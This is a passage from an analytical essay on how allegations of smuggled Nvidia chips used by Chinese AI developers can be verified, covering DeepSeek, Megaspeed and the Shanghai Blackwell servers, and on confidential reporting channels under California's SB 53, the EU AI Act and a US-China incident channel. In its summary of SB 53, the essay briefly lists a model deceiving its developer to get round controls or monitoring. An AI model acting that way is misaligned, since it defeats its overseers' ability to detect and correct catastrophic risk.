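The match would look the same if the chips had been in Malaysia, so even if it is strong evidence about the chips, it doesn't make Inner Mongolia any more likely than Malaysia. There may also have been a legal way to buy them. In June 2026, Stanciuc reported in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* that officials were concerned a gap in the rules had let Chinese companies acquire the chips through overseas subsidiaries.

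The method doesn't help with the June 2025 allegation either. H100s and H800s leave the same fingerprint, so the older models' weights are consistent with both the official's account and Nvidia's.

Outsiders have only partly checked DePue's work. He says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed his results, but he has not named them, and both companies compete with DeepSeek and have accused it of copying their models. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026) cites an analysis from 14 November that found no outsider had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. The data published with DePue's code didn't yet cover V4-Pro. But the code and the models' weights are public, so anyone with access to the right chips can repeat at least the V4-Flash test without having to trust DePue or any government.

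### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, buys Nvidia chips for data centres in Southeast Asia and rents out the computing power to Chinese customers, including Alibaba. This can be legal, but American investigators suspect that some of the chips went on to China, which would be illegal.

In October 2026 the New York Times reported that American officials had concluded that Alice Huang, a top Megaspeed executive, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive (Swan, Haberman and colleagues, 2026, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang reportedly targeted in Chinese spy plot*). Its sources had been briefed on the surveillance of her and spoke on condition of anonymity. The newspaper could not determine which agencies were watching her, why they had started, or what she had passed on.

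Alice Huang did not respond, and the Chinese embassy called the claims groundless smears. The White House and the intelligence agencies declined to comment. Megaspeed said it had hired outside lawyers to investigate. RTTNews' *U.S. Blacklists Megaspeed In Nvidia Chip Probe* (2026) notes that Reuters could not independently verify the espionage claims. No court has ruled on them, and by late November prosecutors had opened a criminal investigation into Megaspeed but had not charged it, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*.

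The sources also said the surveillance was still going on, so publishing the article warned the target. This is the adaptation cost in Carnegie and Carson's theory, and here the people who supplied the intelligence imposed it on their own government. Swan and colleagues suggest, but could not establish, that officials may have avoided warning Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for fear of alerting her.

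The evidence about the chips is separate from the evidence about spying. In late 2024 a Commerce Department official visited Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia and found Nvidia equipment still in its boxes. The official suspected that the equipment might be on its way somewhere else, but it could also have been boxed because the data centre was still being fitted out. Trade records show that Megaspeed's Malaysian sister company bought at least $4.8 billion of equipment containing Nvidia technology between June 2024 and February 2026. The purchases are well documented, but the records don't show where the equipment ended up.

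Nvidia's position is hard to follow. It told the New York Times that Megaspeed was like any other regional customer and that it had already debunked the smuggling claims. But the Commerce and Justice departments said in a joint statement on 17 November that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on an internal "no-sell" list in June 2025 (*U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist*, 2026). Swan and colleagues found that Megaspeed and its affiliates kept buying Nvidia products in 2026, often through intermediaries. Nvidia could have stopped selling to Megaspeed directly while other companies resold its chips, but that would not explain why it described Megaspeed as an ordinary customer.

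On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List. Exporters now need a licence to sell them anything that the export rules cover, and the department will normally refuse one. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the department cited a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion, but didn't say in the rule that any diversion had occurred.

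The department can list a company if it has reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe there is such a risk. It doesn't have to prove a violation or hear the company's side first, though the company can ask for removal afterwards. The Entity List lets a government act openly on a suspicion and accurately describe it as one. But a reader could easily mistake the suspicion for a proven violation, since one headline about the listing ended with "Over China Chip Diversion".

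The consequences are also much the same as if the department had confirmed the suspicion. NextShark reports that Malaysia planned to tell its data centres not to host or serve any of the seven companies. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Alibaba said the department had listed its Singapore unit, Apex, in error.

### Blackwell servers in Shanghai

Four days later, Bloomberg published evidence that did not depend on an anonymous official. According to the story, which The Straits Times ran as *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, a company called Shanghai Shuoyao had offered a rack of Blackwell chips as collateral for a 96 million yuan loan. The lender's regulatory filing gave the rack's serial number and its location in a Shanghai data centre. Another company, Shanghai Kezhan, had described a second Blackwell server at the same site when it borrowed 90 million yuan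 in late 2025.

Bloomberg looked up the serial number in a public warranty database, which listed the maker as Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company, and gave a model name that matched a Blackwell rack. This confirms that the rack exists, but the evidence for its location comes from the filing. A borrower might exaggerate its collateral, though a lender would have good reason to check. Gigabyte would not name the original buyer.

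The Shanghai project has several links to Megaspeed. Shuoyao said it was one of Megaspeed's service providers, and in 2024 Megaspeed used a picture of the project to describe its largest data centre to investors. Alice Huang has ties to companies that invested in the project. But Bloomberg said it had no evidence that Megaspeed itself had diverted hardware there, and it was unclear how the rack had reached China.

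Customs records show that Kezhan received an $11 million air shipment from Malaysia in May 2025, which suggests a possible route. The document described the goods as storage chassis, but the product code was for computing servers and each unit cost about $264,000, far too much for a chassis. The price would fit servers with Nvidia's older Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100.

The filings make Nvidia's earlier scepticism about smuggling look weaker. Jensen Huang once said systems of this kind were too big to smuggle, and the rack weighs more than 1,500 kilograms. The filings still don't confirm the story about DeepSeek. One rack has 72 Blackwell chips, about 3% of the number DePue estimates DeepSeek needed for V4-Pro, and nothing in them connects this site with DeepSeek or Inner Mongolia.

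### Accusations with nobody to judge them

Governments and newspapers made all of these disclosures, and no neutral body could test them. The IAEA at least compares a government's tip with its own files and questions the government that supplied it before telling the Board. The claims the official made to Reuters in February went through no such checks. Reuters could report what the official had refused to explain, but it couldn't inspect the data centre or require DeepSeek to answer.

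Most of the speakers also had something to gain. In February, the US government was debating whether to let Chinese companies buy the H200, a less advanced Nvidia chip. Two former National Security Council officials immediately used the allegation in that debate. One told Reuters it showed why exporting any AI chips to China was dangerous, and the other said that smuggling proved how badly China needed the H200. Nvidia wanted to sell to China, so it had a commercial reason to doubt that smuggling was common.

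The claims could still be true, and the one about Blackwell chips now looks right. But for almost nine months after the official spoke, the public had little basis for judging them except its opinion of the US government, Nvidia and China. People could treat an anonymous statement as confirmation if they already suspected DeepSeek, or dismiss it if they distrusted Washington.

Another problem is that an official who was right about the chips seems more credible about their location, perhaps rightly. But the government might have learned about the chips from a good source and guessed the location. A neutral body could have privately asked about each claim separately and published its confidence in each without naming the source.

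Naming the official would help a little. Fernholz, in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models*, recalls that Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, publicly accused another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, of using banned chips. Kratsios cited American intelligence, so outsiders still couldn't check his evidence, but they knew whom to hold responsible if he was wrong. DePue later found a Blackwell fingerprint in Moonshot's K3 model, though it was again unclear where the chips were.

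### California's SB 53

Some public bodies now receive confidential reports about AI developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. They must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if they find an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public can also report incidents to the Office.

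The act defines four kinds of incident:

- Somebody gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- Outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

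A secret training run isn't on the list of incidents that can trigger a report. The list covers some cases of a model deceiving its developer, but if a developer deceives the state about a model, a report is triggered only when some other harm follows.

Whistleblowers have a better chance of exposing concealment. The act protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the state Attorney General or a federal authority. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must regularly send the Office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, so an employee who knows that the company has left a secret model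 out of these assessments may have a violation to report. The act does not protect an engineer who only installs the chips, though California's general whistleblower law might still help.

Even these duties would not cover many of the projects that worry export officials. If DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 2,500 Blackwells for three months, at the 35% efficiency that DePue assumes, it used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about a fifth of California's threshold.

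SB 53 exempts incident reports, whistleblower reports and the companies' risk summaries from the state's public records law, so a journalist can't obtain them by request. The Attorney General and the Office may pass incident and whistleblower reports to the Governor, the Legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. They must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

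Starting in 2027, the Office must publish annual summaries of the incidents it has reviewed, with the information anonymised and combined, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports. The act requires officials to review a report but not to confirm it, so an unconfirmed report can appear in a public summary, though readers won't learn which company it was about. This is fair to an innocent developer, but it means the public gets no warning about a particular project from the summaries.

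The act has no procedure for naming a developer based on an unconfirmed report, and it sets no standard of evidence for a public warning. The Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. A suit would make the allegation public and let the company answer it in court, but only once the state was confident enough to sue.

### The EU AI Office

The European Commission opened a whistleblower channel for its AI Office in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a company can use any official EU language to report suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act. An encrypted inbox lets them stay anonymous while answering follow-up questions, which investigators will often need to ask when a tip is incomplete.

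The EU's AI Act deals with undeclared models more directly than SB 53 does. Under Article 52, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model meeting the criteria for "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model meets them if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. If the Commission learns of such a model and has not been notified, it can designate the model as having systemic risk. An independent scientific panel can also alert the AI Office, with reasons, if it suspects that a model meets the criteria.

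The act mainly covers models on the European market, so it largely couldn't be used against a government that trained a model in secret and kept it for its own use. It would be better suited to use against a company that sold a model in Europe and hid how much computing it had used.

Article 78 requires the Commission to respect the confidentiality of information it obtains in its work, particularly to protect trade secrets, investigations, legal proceedings and security interests. The Commission must publish a list of the models with systemic risk, so it can disclose a conclusion it has reached about a model. The act does not similarly require it to publish the tip that led to that conclusion, and a premature announcement could damage the investigation that Article 78 is meant to protect. Before it fines a provider of a general-purpose model, the Commission must share its preliminary findings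 with the company and hear its answer.

Whistleblowers have more freedom to publish than the AI Office does. Since August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, provided they had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true. They can usually go public with the same protection if the authorities fail to take appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. They can go public immediately if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger, or that reporting to an authority is unlikely to work, for example because someone may conceal or destroy the evidence.

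So in Europe an employee may lawfully publish an unconfirmed claim that the authority receiving it would normally keep secret. The exception for threatened evidence is sensible, since a company can delete a training log much faster than Syria could bury a reactor. But publication may also prompt the company to delete the log. To protect the accused, the Directive requires penalties for people who knowingly report or publish false information. It also requires authorities to protect the identity of the accused while they investigate, although this can't achieve much once the whistleblower has named them.

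### The US–China incident channel

Chinese authorities don't have to answer to California or the European Union about a secret project on Chinese territory. However, at a summit in Washington in September 2026, President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed on a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and on what the Chinese foreign ministry called a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House used nearly the same words but replaced "AI" with "SI", for super intelligence, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

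Neither government publicly said what would count as an incident. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said on 10 November that the channel would let the two countries alert each other to serious incidents, and that the dialogue would cover how to test advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between them. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing public about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

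The specialists who spoke to VOA mostly talked about accidents and attacks. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that an AI agent breaking into the other country's websites might trigger a notification. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo added that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents so that it could pass on the warnings.

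The next exchange was due in Shenzhen around the Asia-Pacific summit on 18 and 19 November. On 17 November, EconoTimes still described it as upcoming, as did The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* shortly before the summit. These reports show that the governments planned the exchange, but not that it took place.

Neither the published terms of the channel nor the planned agenda covered suspected concealment. Bessent described a system in which each government warns the other about incidents involving its own models. A covert training run that goes as planned produces no incident, so the government that ordered it has no reason to report it.

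An American official could still use the channel to ask privately about a suspicious data centre in Inner Mongolia, but doing so would reveal which site the United States was watching. The published terms also don't require China to reply or let anyone visit.
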